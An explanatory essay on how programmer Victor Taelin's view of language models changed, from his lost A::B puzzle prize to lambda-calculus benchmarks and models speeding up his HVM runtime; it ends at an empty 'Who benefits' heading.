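# Victor Taelin's changing views on what language models can do, from the A::B challenge to Bend

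## The A::B challenge and what Taelin conceded

Victor Taelin designs programming languages and the software that runs them. In April 2024, Taelin declared that GPT-style language models would never solve a small symbol puzzle, offered $10,000 to anyone who could show otherwise, and lost the money in about two days. Taelin has publicly judged new models ever since, mostly by trying them on HVM and Bend, two projects based on unusual computer science.

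Lambda calculus is a minimal programming language that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. It contains only functions, so programmers have to make numbers and lists out of functions too. The number two, for instance, can be the function that takes another function and applies it twice, written λf.λx.f(f x). Interaction nets are a way of running programs as graphs. Wherever two neighbouring nodes face each other, a fixed rule rewrites that pair. Each rule depends only on the pair it rewrites, so a computer can rewrite many pairs at once, in any order, and still reach the same result.

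HVM is Taelin's series of runtimes (programs that execute other programs) that work in this way. The 2026 version is HVM5. Bend is his programming language. He rewrote it in 2026, and the new version also checks mathematical proofs about programs, such as a proof that a sorting function always returns a sorted list.

### The puzzle

The puzzle looks like an interaction net flattened into a line. Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, the short file that served as the problem statement, defined four tokens: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. Any row of them is a program. Where two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, one of four rules applies. Two of the rules delete a pair whose letters match, so `A# #A` vanishes and so does `B# #B`. The other two make tokens with different letters change places: `A# #B` turns into `#B A#`, and `B# #A` into `#A B#`. The solver keeps going until no # signs face each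 other. Taelin's worked example takes three steps:

```
B# A# #B #A B#
B# #B A# #A B#
A# #A B#
B#
```

In the first row, only the middle pair, `A# #B`, has its `#` signs facing each other, so those two tokens swap. That puts `B#` next to `#B`, and they cancel out. Then `A#` and `#A` cancel out, and only `B#` is left.

A child can do this because each step only requires looking at two neighbouring tokens and choosing among four rules. No strategy is needed, because the order of the steps makes no difference. Each token has only one # sign and so can face only one neighbour, which means that two active pairs never overlap. The number of steps is also limited. Tokens with the sign on the right only move right, the others only move left, and any two of them meet at most once. The worst row of n tokens therefore has half of them moving right, all placed before the other half, with no cancellations.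 It takes (n/2)² steps, which is 36 for a row of 12 and 100 for a row of 20. Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge*, the page that set out the contest, gave the same two maximums and an average of six steps for a random 12-token row. Taelin rated the task as far easier than the long division that schools teach in third grade.

### The claim

Taelin published the puzzle on X as "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". Taelin used "GPT" (generative pre-trained transformer) for any language model built on the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design that underlies nearly all chatbots. *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, reproduces the post, in which Taelin called the puzzle a "great proof that GPTs have 0 reasoning capabilities outside of their training set". Taelin did not expect a system to cure cancer if an average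 15-year-old could beat it at some intellectual task, and suggested that it might be time to look for new algorithms before anyone spent trillions on training a bigger GPT.

That statement combines a prediction about one puzzle with a diagnosis and a forecast, and a prize could test only the prediction. Taelin argued for the diagnosis and the forecast in a list of questions and answers on the contest page. Taelin claimed that transformers cannot carry out long symbolic manipulations, "no matter how much you scale them", and that long reasoning consists of such manipulations. Taelin believed that learning new concepts and proving hard theorems both require long reasoning. Taelin expected AI of some other design to solve the puzzle eventually, so the scepticism was limited to transformers.

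The argument has a sensible basis, because a model that writes out one step after another and never corrects itself has to get every step right. If it applies each rule correctly 99% of the time, it will finish a 24-step row correctly about 79% of the time and a 100-step row about 37% of the time. To reach 90% on 24-step rows, it needs roughly 99.6% accuracy per step. Anyone who makes occasional mistakes would have the same difficulty with long computations. But this arithmetic doesn't show that the error rate couldn't fall, and Taelin needed to show that to conclude that models would never succeed, rather than that they were unreliable. He referred to specific limitations of the transformer but didn't say which of them would keep the error rate high.

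### The prize

To win, an entrant had to write a prompt (the instructions a model receives before the problem) with which some model would solve random 12-token rows at least 90% of the time, which in practice meant 45 correct answers out of 50. Entrants could pick any existing public transformer model. The prompt could be up to 8K tokens long, where "token" means a short chunk of text that a language model reads or writes, not an item in a row. It could contain anything, including examples, code, papers, and offers of money to the model. The model could then use up to 32K tokens in a single reply to work through the steps, and it had to end with the literal answer.

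Taelin ruled out fine-tuning on the problem, internet access and code interpreters. The ban on code interpreters mattered because a few lines of ordinary code can solve any A::B problem. One contestant reported good results from ChatGPT, but another pointed out that its code interpreter had been running in the background.

The 12-token length was a revision. The original post had ended with a 7-token row, `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`, which reduces to `#A B# B#` in seven steps. Many readers took that row to be the whole challenge. Taelin replied that it was only an example, apologised, and granted that the original statement was "absolutely wrong" about rows that short. The four kinds of token allow 16,384 different 7-token rows and about 16.8 million 12-token rows. Taelin noted that somebody could put the solutions to all the 7-token rows in a prompt (though probably not in one of 8K tokens).

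Some people accused Taelin of moving the goalposts, with some justification, because the post had said "never" without mentioning a length. Asked whether anyone could win the new version, Taelin said that some prompting techniques already in circulation looked interesting, and that the length of 12 was meant to make a solution possible. By then Taelin had limited the "never" claim to rows of 20, still saying that no GPT would ever handle them without a code interpreter.

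### How it fell

The first attempts supported Taelin's claim. *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, an issue of the newsletter AINews, reports that leading models began at about 10% success and that contestants pushed the figure above 90% within 48 hours. The winner was Bob (@futuristfrog), a pseudonymous X user. Commenters on the Manifold question credited the solution to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model.

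A second contest, which left a more detailed record, offered $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that got a model to solve ten of 12 rows. A contestant called choltha won with Claude 3 Opus and a prompt that choltha said was essentially the work of another user, aniemerg. The whole run cost $2.76. Another contestant, ismellpillows, posted a log with 11 of 12 correct answers for $1.85, but lost in a dispute over the deadline. This result is more telling because it came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. A model that was a year old when Taelin wrote "never" could already do the task nearly every time, given suitable instructions.

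One entry scored eight out of 12, but three of its four misses happened because the model hit a 4,096-token output cap before it had finished, and only one was a wrong answer. Weaker models did fail in the way Taelin had described. choltha could not get Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, up to ten out of 12, and a commenter who tried the open-weight Mixtral models saw them rewrite pairs that were not facing each other. The same architecture therefore failed at one level of capability and succeeded at another, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that no amount of scaling could lift.

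The notation probably caused some of the early trouble. Language models do not read character by character, and strings such as `A# #A` may break into chunks at awkward places. One commenter on *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* suspected this, renamed the four tokens A, B, C and D, added a few hints, and found that GPT-4 made only one mistake. This was one trial by one person, but ismellpillows's prompt also replaced the tokens with other symbols, and it worked.

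### What Taelin gave up, and what Taelin did not

Taelin conceded on the contest page that "the challenge has been beaten." This result and his earlier admission about 7-token rows refuted the claim that transformers cannot carry out the computation, at least for rows of up to 12 tokens. Transformers can follow rules they have just been given for a couple of dozen steps, on rows they have almost certainly never seen.

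Before anyone had won, Taelin wrote that a win would not show that GPTs could solve the problem in general, and pointed to rows of 20, where a careful person can carry out a hundred operations almost without error. Taelin compared this to the work of the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, who multiplied 20-digit numbers with better than 99% accuracy. The announcement of the loss did not retract this claim, or the view that a transformer could not sustain the long reasoning that new concepts and hard theorems demand. The result did not require Taelin to retract either, because executing a known procedure for 24 steps does not show that a model can find a new one.

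But it did remove the best evidence for those claims. In the original post, Taelin had offered the puzzle as proof that GPTs could not reason outside their training data, and had based his conclusion about science on that proof. Once models solved the puzzle, anyone who still held that conclusion needed another reason for it.

### Who did the reasoning?

Some onlookers thought Taelin had conceded too much. The prompt in his original post stated the rules plainly, gave one example, and asked for an answer. The winning prompts were much longer, and people had spent many hours tuning them. A commenter on the Manifold question called the solution "comically long and verbose" and considered the plain problem much harder for a language model. An entry by Meta-Sean (2024) for Claude 3 Opus, for example, opens with a pep talk to the model and then presents the rules as a Python function, `feeltheagi`,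 which the model is to apply recursively to the user's row. A human had already turned the description into an algorithm, and the model only had to run it. On this view, the real reasoning took place before the model saw the prompt.

The reply is that the model still had to work out each row for itself, since the prompt was complete before the test rows existed and no 8K-token prompt can hold the answers to 16.8 million of them. People also learn long division from a teacher who shows them the method with examples, and nobody concludes that the teacher is doing their sums. Taelin's argument also centred on an inability to carry out long symbolic manipulations, and using a detailed prompt is not cheating on a test of that ability.

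Both sides are right about different things. The contest settled whether the models of early 2024 could execute the procedure, but not whether they could work out a reliable procedure by themselves from the problem statement alone. That second ability is closer to what Taelin meant by learning something new, and it is what the Manifold question was meant to test. The question required the original wording, rows of at least 20 tokens and no outside tools. At one point before GPT-5 came out, traders put the chance of success at 78%.

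The contestants of April 2024 had to write thousands of tokens of instructions to get Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 to work through a puzzle with four rules. Later that year, models began to do more of this work themselves. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Much of this training uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as puzzles in mathematics and code, and rewards the model when it gets them right. According to an account on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, models learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations, and to go back and forth between approaches, without anyone showing them how. Every notable AI lab released at least one reasoning model in 2025.

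## Taelin's verdicts on o1, o3 and the models of 2025

A public puzzle is less useful as a test once people publish ways to solve it. After A::B, Taelin mostly judged new models on problems from his own work: bugs in HVM, rewrites of its source files, and small lambda calculus functions. He usually knew the answer already, so he could tell a correct reply from one that only looked correct.

### Problems that were not on the internet

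In *INVERT A BINARY TREE*, Taelin offered $10,000 for a second time. A binary tree is a structure that splits in two at every node until it reaches its leaves, which hold the values. Inverting one normally means swapping left and right at every node, a stock interview question with many answers online. Taelin instead wanted the leaves numbered from left to right in binary and each leaf moved to the position whose number has the same digits in reverse. In a tree of eight leaves, the leaf at 001 goes to 100 and the leaf at 011 goes to 110, so leaves that began in the order 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 end up as 0 4 2 6 1 5 3 7.

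This is easy with a list and some arithmetic on the positions, but Taelin ruled that out by requiring a single recursive function (one that calls itself on smaller pieces of the problem) of type `Bit -> Tree -> Tree`. The function takes a bit and a tree, returns a tree, and has no other memory. One solution uses the bit to switch between two jobs. With the bit on, the function rearranges each half of the tree separately, then calls itself on the result with the bit off. With the bit off, it interleaves the two halves, so 0 2 1 3 and 4 6 5 7 become 0 4 2 6 1 5 3 7. Interleaving needs two trees and the type allows only one, so the solver has to notice that two trees under the same node form a single tree.

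Taelin chose the problem because, as far as he knew, it was "somehow NOT on the internet". In mtimmerm's copy of *INVERT A BINARY TREE*, Taelin also gives the reason that people could solve it, as he had in about an hour. Unlike A::B, the new challenge gave the model only the goal and left it to work out a procedure.

Other prompts used rules that were rare in models' training data. Taelin's *The Interaction Calculus*, a prompt from February 2025, describes a relative of lambda calculus that differs from it in three ways. Each variable may occur at most once. A variable may occur anywhere in the program, even outside the function that introduces it. A new basic term, the superposition, holds two values at once. In almost any other language, a function that squares a number can compute x × x. That uses x twice, so in this calculus the programmer must first copy x explicitly and then multiply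 the copies. Patterns learned from ordinary programs therefore produce errors.

On 6 May 2025 Taelin posted another prompt about the same calculus, titled "Insanely hard prompt - question and answer". Once a question and its answer are both public, later models may train on them, so keeping a prompt private gives good protection only until Taelin shares it. His posts also rarely gave the number of attempts, followed no published protocol, and often appeared within days of a model's release. His expertise matters because few other people could check these answers at all, but the posts are first impressions based on a small number of trials.

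### The models before GPT-5

*Victor Taelin's notes on Gemini 3*, which reproduces most of a long review that Taelin posted in November 2025, lists which model solved each of three lambda calculus problems. All three concern tuples, which are fixed-length lists. In lambda calculus a tuple is a function, so (a, b, c) takes another function k and applies it to the three elements, written k a b c. The problems ask for code that handles tuples of any length n. Map applies a function to every element, fold combines all the elements into one result, and rotl moves the first element to the end. The program can't loop over positions, as it would in an ordinary language, because a lambda tuple passes all its elements to k at once. It has to construct a k that takes exactly n elements.

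Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, solved map in February 2025. OpenAI had released o1, o1 pro and o3-mini by then, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, but the record lists none of them. This suggests that they had not solved map, but the evidence is weak because the record is informal. It lists GPT-5 as solving fold, although Taelin had written in August that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved it first.

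Taelin was more explicit about o3, which OpenAI (2025) introduced on 16 April as one of its two smartest models to date. In August he wrote that o3 had not been usable for serious programming. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a round-up of reactions to GPT-5. Taelin had been using o3 for everything except code, for which he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and, very occasionally, Gemini 2.5 when Opus failed. He had tried o3 on his own project, though. A session log among his public code snippets shows it running in the folder for Bend, in a mode labelled "suggest".

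Taelin valued Opus for its reliability and o3 for its intelligence, and said that a model with both would completely change how he worked. In the summer of 2025, he trusted Opus most with code, even though reasoning models were better at his puzzles. He said Opus did not need its thinking mode to be great.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to a mixed reception. Taelin told the doubters that they were "all wrong" and that GPT-5 was "a leap". It had just solved several very hard debugging prompts that no earlier AI had solved, and had designed a Game Boy-style game with more detail than he had seen from any other model. It still failed at ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters), and Taelin did not yet know whether it was usable for serious programming.

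GPT-5 also solved fold. Its solution was smaller than Deep Think's, and Taelin then noticed that it was identical to his own, which he called incredible. GPT-5 may have seen his solution somewhere, but short lambda terms leave little room for variation, so two people who each find the most direct solution may well write the same thing.

In the post, Taelin admitted that he had rushed his previous one, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and said he had been wary of posting too fast and regretting it again. He still thought that people were underestimating those models.

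Some of the disagreement about GPT-5 arose because the name covered several models, and a router chose which one answered each request. The academic Ethan Mollick reported that the router treated one of his problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. Mowshowitz took Taelin's praise to be about GPT-5-Thinking, the version that reasons at length, and thought many of the complaints could be about the quick version. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic than Taelin, judging GPT-5 to be a good set of models but not a great one.

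### Where A::B stands

On 2 July 2025, about a month before GPT-5's release, traders in the Manifold market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* put the chance of success at 79%, one point higher than in January.

*Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* was also hard to judge. Its author would decide what counted as "good consistency", and would cancel the question if GPT-5 came with a code interpreter that couldn't be turned off. The question required only that the model be called GPT-5 or something very similar. OpenAI gave that name to both a quick model and a reasoning model, so one could pass while the other failed.

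The question's 20-token rows are also hard. On the worst of them, a model that never corrects itself would need about 99.9% accuracy per step to succeed nine times in ten. Most rows take far fewer steps, and the task is easier for reasoning models because they can go back and check a step.

Taelin's posts on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 describe many tests, but not A::B. The best-documented results on the puzzle are still those of April 2024, which came from 12-token rows and elaborate prompts. Later models have solved problems that seem much harder, but this is indirect evidence that they can handle 20-token rows from the plain statement of the puzzle. Fold and rotl are harder than A::B in that a model has to devise the method, but the answers are short. Success on them is therefore stronger evidence against Taelin's old doubt that models could find anything new than against his doubt that they could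 carry out a hundred steps without a mistake.

### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Taelin posted his review immediately. He wrote that it beat GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and everything else "by far" on his hardest problems.

His main exhibit was rotl. Every other model wrote a term about five times as long that did not work. Gemini 3 wrote one that fitted on a single line, was half as complex as Taelin's own solution, and took a fifth of the time he had needed. With names for its parts, it looks like this:

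```
rotl  = λn.λt.λk. t (λx. n layer last skip k)

layer = λg.λh. h (g take)
take  = λq.λr.λs. q (r s)
skip  = λu. u
last  = λu.λf. f x
```

For the tuple (a, b, c), the result should be k b c a. The tuple t passes a first, and the function saves it as x. The number n applies a function n times, so here it stacks n copies of `layer`. Each layer runs one instruction and passes the instruction `take` to the next layer down. `take` accepts one more element and applies k to it, and at the bottom `last` adds the saved a. So k becomes k b, then k b c, then k b c a.

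The counting is difficult because setting `a` aside leaves n − 1 elements, but n repeats an operation n times. Subtracting one from this kind of number is notoriously clumsy in lambda calculus. Gemini 3's term avoids the subtraction by giving its top layer the instruction `skip`, which does nothing, so n layers take exactly n − 1 elements.

In August the best model had matched Taelin's answer to one problem, and in November the best model improved on his answer to another. Taelin called this kind of test "cheat proof", because whenever a model solved his hardest problem he wrote a harder one, "moving the goalpost a little bit". Critics had accused him of doing that with A::B, and by now it was openly his method. Changing the problems keeps old answers from helping new models, but it also makes progress over several years hard to measure. In June 2026 Taelin said that models had solved all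 his private prompts.

Gemini 3 also did well on HVM. Taelin asked several models to rewrite `HVM4.hs`, a source file from the version of HVM he was developing, with a few changes to its core, and inspected the trickiest functions. Every model except Gemini 3 made mistakes that would have caused serious bugs. According to *Victor Taelin's notes on Gemini 3*, models had been unusable for HVM's core functions because they struggled with restrictions such as linearity, which limits how often a variable may occur. Gemini 3's success seems to answer the question he had left open about GPT-5 in August, at least for this part of his work.

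Gemini 3 impressed Taelin less on other tasks. When he asked for a complete web app in one go, GPT-5.1 produced everything he wanted with no bugs, while Gemini 3's file was a third of the size, with many bugs and missing features. Gemini 3 also wrote a bad story, and often rewrote whole files when he wanted a small repair. Given a prompt based on a case of early meningitis, it dismissed meningitis altogether. It also had trouble writing code that would cause a temporary error. If a type already had a generic instance of `Show`, the Haskell feature that turns values into text, Gemini 3 often struggled to write a custom one. Having both is an error, and the model did not account for Taelin deleting the generic one afterwards.

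### One bug in HVM4

A few weeks before the release, Taelin was stuck on a bug in HVM4 and complained publicly that no AI could solve it. Somebody then ran his prompt on LMSys, a site for comparing models, where an older saved version of a model, apparently Gemini 3, found the cause.

The cause was a stack underflow, meaning that the runtime removed more from its stack than it should have. The stack holds the parts of an expression that the runtime sets aside while it evaluates another part, and the newest item is always removed first. The fix replaced `WNF_SPOS < 0` with `WNF_SPOS < spos`. The names suggest that the old test checked whether the stack had run out altogether, while the new one checks whether it is back where the current evaluation started.

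The difference matters when one evaluation starts in the middle of another. Suppose five items are already on the stack. The inner evaluation adds two, processes them, and should then stop. If it stops only at zero, it also removes the outer evaluation's five items. The faulty line is hard to spot because it looks normal and works whenever the stack starts empty. The underflow occurred only in one optimisation, and this kind of damage tends to show up later, some distance from the line that caused it.

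Taelin said this was the first time an AI had solved a real problem before he could. The released Gemini 3 solved half of the old debugging prompts he tried, including bugs that had once taken him hours, but it failed on the stack underflow. Taelin concluded that either Google had a smarter unreleased version or he had been very lucky the first time. The second explanation would not require much luck. If a model finds a bug in half of its attempts, two attempts will produce one success and one failure half the time. Running each version ten times would have helped considerably in distinguishing the two explanations.

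## The case that models now outdo Taelin on hard technical work

By the end of 2025, models had beaten Taelin at a few of his own problems, including rotl and a bug in HVM4. Two results from 2026 suggest that they outdo him much more broadly. In April, the best models wrote correct programs for nine-tenths of the problems in LamBench, Taelin's lambda calculus benchmark, with one attempt at each. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable worked on HVM5 for two hours and made one test program almost 18 times faster. If a model can find a speedup that Taelin had missed in his own software, it is hard to name a technical task on which he is still safely ahead.

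### Programs made entirely of functions

LamBench consists of 120 programming problems. For each one, the model receives a description, a specification of how the data is encoded, and test cases. It must reply with one program in Lamb, a minimal lambda calculus language, that defines a term called `@main`. The test software then runs the program on every input, and a single wrong output fails the problem. The model gets one attempt and is meant to have no tools, so it can't run its program before submitting it.

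The problems range in difficulty from adding two numbers to writing a Sudoku solver, a type checker, or a SAT solver, which checks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. These algorithms are in textbooks, but having to write them in lambda calculus is unusual.

Numbers that work by repeating a function, as in rotl, are called Church numerals. To add m and n, a program applies f to x n times and then m more times:

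```
add = λm.λn.λf.λx. m f (n f x)
```

Lists need an encoding too, and LamBench uses more than one. Here is the list [a, b] in the encodings named after Church and the logician Dana Scott, with a function that adds up the elements of each kind of list:

```
Church:  [a, b] = λc.λn. c a (c b n)
         sum    = λxs. xs add 0

Scott:   [a, b] = λc.λn. c a [b]
         sum    = λxs. xs (λhead.λtail. add head (sum tail)) 0
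```

A Church list contains its own loop. Given `add` and 0, a list of a and b reduces to `add a (add b 0)`. A Scott list only provides its first element and the rest of the list, so `sum` has to call itself on the rest. Removing the first element is trivial with a Scott list but awkward with a Church list. A program written for one encoding generally fails on the other, so a model that has memorised a standard solution still has to adapt it to the specification.

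The harness runs programs by beta-reduction, which is how lambda calculus calls a function. To apply λx.body to an argument, it replaces x in the body with the argument. *Benchmarking AI on lambda calculus tasks*, a forum thread about LamBench, explains that names can clash during this substitution. Applying λx.λy.x to an outside variable y should give a function that ignores its input and returns the outside y, but careless substitution gives λy.y, which returns its input.

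A participant in that thread worried that scores could be arbitrary, because a program often contains several calls that could run next and LamBench might not fix the order. This is a small problem at most, because Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 that any two orders that both finish reach the same result, and the harness checks only the result. The order still matters when one choice finishes and another runs forever, so a model needs some idea of how Lamb evaluates programs.

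### The scores

AI Beat, a blog about AI, reported results for 22 models in April 2026. They included:

| Model | Problems solved, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 106 |
| GPT-5.5 (first run) | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55 |
| Grok 4.20 | 55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 |
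| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |

The top LamBench scores are hard to reconcile with Taelin's view in 2024 that GPTs couldn't reason outside their training data. A::B only required models to follow given rules, but on LamBench they wrote whole algorithms in a language that, as AI Beat points out, is almost certainly rare in their training data.

But LamBench compares models only with one another, so it doesn't directly show that they outdo Taelin. He could presumably solve most of the problems with enough time and a computer to test his programs. He might do much worse under the conditions the models faced. Few people could write a Sudoku solver in pure lambda calculus, without running it once, and have it pass every test. Models therefore probably beat most experts at LamBench as Taelin set it up, but partly because people usually test their programs as they write them.

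Most of the problems also involve writing known algorithms in an unfamiliar form. A model can't just copy the ordinary solutions, because they rely on arrays and mutable variables that lambda calculus lacks, but it doesn't have to invent an algorithm. LamBench therefore provides little evidence about Taelin's old doubt that transformers could come up with new concepts.

### Why did three models score 0?

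Three of the models listed by the blog AI Beat scored between 45% and 48%, which fits badly with its account of a sudden leap from 0 to 72%. AI Beat took the zeros as a sign that older models couldn't build lambda terms at all and that the next generation could.

The zeros are also hard to believe on their own. GPT-5 had solved Taelin's fold problem in August 2025, and Grok 3 had solved map six months before that. Both problems are harder than adding two Church numerals, which GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, supposedly couldn't do. Opus 4.5 could also program well. One programmer who discussed LamBench on the forum Hacker News, cmrdporcupine, named the release of Opus 4.5, along with GPT-5.2 and 5.3, as the biggest boost to productivity. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem would score 0 out of 120 only about 0.2% of the time, so three such scores need a common cause that affects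 every answer.

That cause could be a fault in the test setup, such as failed requests, replies cut off partway, or a harness that couldn't find the program in the reply. It could also be a mistake the models made every time, such as misunderstanding Lamb's syntax. A syntax error would be a real but shallow failure, which a model could fix after seeing one error message. The models' saved replies would show which explanation is right.

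Other results from the same benchmark make a setup fault more plausible. GPT-5.5 solved 89 problems in the first run, and several people on Hacker News found it odd that it had done worse than the older GPT-5.4. The commenter no_op then linked to new results from Taelin, who had rerun GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests directly to a model. The first run had apparently gone through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself over many steps). In the rerun, GPT-5.5 moved to the top of the table. If the other scores stayed the same, it must have solved at least 108 problems, 19 more than before.

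Codex can't be the whole explanation because, as auggierose objected, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5 through Codex. But the rerun does show that the same model's score can change by a sixth of the benchmark depending on how the tester accesses it. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, appeared in the table under two labels with very different scores, and adrian_b couldn't find an explanation of how the entries differed. Companies that host open-weight models often run quantized versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and money but can give worse answers.

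These problems cast more doubt on the zeros than on the high scores, because a broken setup can easily make a good model fail but will rarely make a bad model write a working SAT solver. However, the models see test cases. If the harness checks the program on those same cases, a model could pass by writing a program that recognises the inputs and returns the stored outputs. Reading the programs would expose this too, and nothing in the discussion suggests that it happened.

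### One attempt per problem

The commenter dataviz1000 objected that LamBench gives each model only one attempt at each problem. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so dataviz1000 wanted to see results after five, 15 and 45 attempts. In reply, yorwba asked why 45, and calculated that distinguishing a model that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 51% would take 39,440 answers per model, or 329 attempts at each of the 120 problems. More attempts would only measure performance on these problems more precisely. To predict how a model would do on other problems, Taelin would have to add more problems to the benchmark.

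Judging whether models are good at this work doesn't require such precision. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its total will typically vary by about three between runs, and at 74% by about five. So solving two more problems isn't enough to rank Opus 4.6 above Opus 4.7, and the order of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 in the first table doesn't support any conclusion. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 108 and 55, or the change in GPT-5.5's score.

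More attempts at each problem would help clarify what a score of 108 means. The model might solve the same 108 problems every time and never the other 12, or it might solve nearly every problem in nine attempts out of ten. In the second case, a programmer who ran it twice and tested the results would almost always get a correct program. adrian_b similarly argued in favour of cheap models that people who run one on their own computer can make many attempts, so one failure on LamBench doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem.

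The ban on tools probably makes the models look worse than they are in practice. The commenter amluto couldn't see why a company like DeepSeek would spend limited resources on training a model to write programs without running them, since its users wouldn't work that way. With a Lamb interpreter, a model could find its own mistakes and try again, as Taelin would.

LamBench is also difficult to use as a measure of progress because later models may have trained on it. Unlike Taelin's private prompts, its repository is public and contains solutions as well as problems. noosphr suggested testing models on randomly generated lambda expressions instead. That would avoid leaked answers, but if the task were only to evaluate the expressions, it would be closer to A::B than to LamBench, since the model would be following rules rather than writing programs.

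### The Fourier transform that no model could write

LamBench includes at least two problems on the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which breaks a signal down into frequencies. According to the Hacker News discussion, every model failed them, although FFT programs are common online and the usual algorithm is short. That algorithm, by James Cooley and John Tukey, separates the values at even positions from those at odd positions, transforms each half the same way, and combines the results.

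A commenter called the_data_nerd blamed lambda calculus. Ordinary FFT programs look up values in an array by their position and overwrite them. A Church list doesn't allow direct access by position, so each lookup takes steps proportional to the list's length. Models also have few examples to copy that avoid arrays.

This explains why the problem is unfamiliar, but less of it applies to LamBench than it seems. The commenter marvinborner pointed out that one of the two problems stores its data in Church trees and that both use balanced ternary numbers. In balanced ternary, each digit is −1, 0 or 1 and multiplies a power of three. The number 100 is 81 + 27 − 9 + 1, which takes five digits, whereas the Church numeral for 100 applies a function a hundred times. If a tree's first branching separates even positions from odd ones, the algorithm can take the two halves without looking up any positions.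 Repeating that split gives the reversed-digit order from Taelin's binary tree challenge. Taelin had also published a tutorial on the FFT in lambda calculus.

amluto suspected the question itself. An FFT multiplies its values by roots of unity, numbers that give 1 when raised to a certain power. These can be complex numbers, or whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit like the hours on a clock, and a program for one system won't work for the other. amluto couldn't tell from the terse prompt which numbers Taelin meant. ChatGPT also found it ambiguous, and could explain the "GN numbers" in the problem only after seeing the solution. Another commenter replied that lambda calculus can express any kind of number, which is true but doesn't tell the model which kind to use.

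The models may have failed because the algorithm is difficult as well as because of the wording. But models that differ by 50 problems on the rest of the benchmark all fail this question, and a programmer can't work out what it requires. The question needs rewriting before anyone treats these failures as evidence of a limit on the models.

### HVM5

HVM5 allows a more direct comparison with Taelin, because models worked on code that he had written and presumably wanted to be fast. The commenter tromp, who works on lambda calculus, admired HVM but explained that the simple way of turning lambda terms into interaction nets gives wrong results for some programs. Bend restricts programmers to the programs for which it works. More complicated translations would handle the rest, but tromp doubted that they would clearly beat the simple engine he already used. Speed is central to the project because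 people will accept Bend's restrictions only if interaction nets run programs much faster.

On 9 June 2026, Taelin posted about Fable's attempt to speed up HVM5 and compared it with two earlier attempts. In the first, 32 GPT agents worked for about 20 hours each, or 640 hours in total, and made the runtime up to twice as fast. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6% to 34% in eight hours. In two hours, Fable cut the time for one benchmark from 0.691 seconds to 0.039, which is 17.7 times faster, and made HVM5 1.22 times faster overall.

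The runs started from different code, so these figures don't show that Fable is nine times better than the GPT agents, even though the 17.7 and the "up to twice" are both best results. A model that starts later may have fewer easy improvements left to make because others have already made them. It may also start with a new inefficiency that nobody has noticed, and then a simple fix can produce a huge gain. A fair test would give every model the same starting code, benchmarks and amount of time, and repeat each run.

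If the overall speedup of 1.22 is a geometric mean, the usual way to average speedups, then a set of about 14 benchmarks could produce it with one speedup of 17.7 and no change in the other 13. Most users would notice a modest improvement, but those whose programs resembled that one benchmark would notice an enormous one.

Fable's optimisation discards unused branches of pattern matches, which explains why the gain could be so uneven. A pattern match chooses what to do based on the form of a value. For example, a function that adds up a list has one branch for an empty list and one for a list with elements. Once the runtime detects that the list has an element, it can discard the branch for the empty list.

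Most runtimes never enter a branch they don't need. But in an interaction net, every branch can be part of the graph, and copying a function can mean copying all its branches. The runtime may then copy and rewrite nodes whose results the program never uses, and erasing them takes more rewrites. Discarding a branch early avoids this work. A program that repeatedly copies functions with large unused branches could run many times faster, while one that mostly does arithmetic would hardly change. The basic idea is old, so Fable's achievement was to recognise how much HVM5 was losing without it and to make the change inside an unusual runtime.

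Fable also found a bug in Taelin's code where one bit had two meanings. Runtimes save memory by packing several pieces of information into one number, with individual bits for yes-or-no facts. One part of a program might set a bit to mean that a node is shared, while another part reads the same bit to mean that the node has finished evaluating. Each part looks correct by itself. The error appears only when a node passes from one to the other, and the program may then skip work it still needs to do. As with the stack underflow in HVM4, finding this kind of bug requires keeping distant parts of the code in mind at once.

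The bug is better evidence than the speedup in one respect, because it is easier to check. Once a model has pointed out that a bit has two meanings, Taelin can read the code that uses it and check whether it does. He had not yet audited the optimisation when he posted. It has to discard every useless branch while keeping any that the program might still need. In a calculus with superpositions, for example, one value can be an empty list and a non-empty list at the same time, so both branches matter. Correct benchmark results are encouraging, but they can't cover every such case.

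Although an audit is still outstanding, the result supports a limited version of the claim. In only two hours, Fable found bugs and speedups in HVM5 that Taelin had missed. But Taelin had designed the runtime, chosen the goal and written the code that Fable improved, so the result doesn't show that Fable can outdo him at designing a system.

### Who benefits

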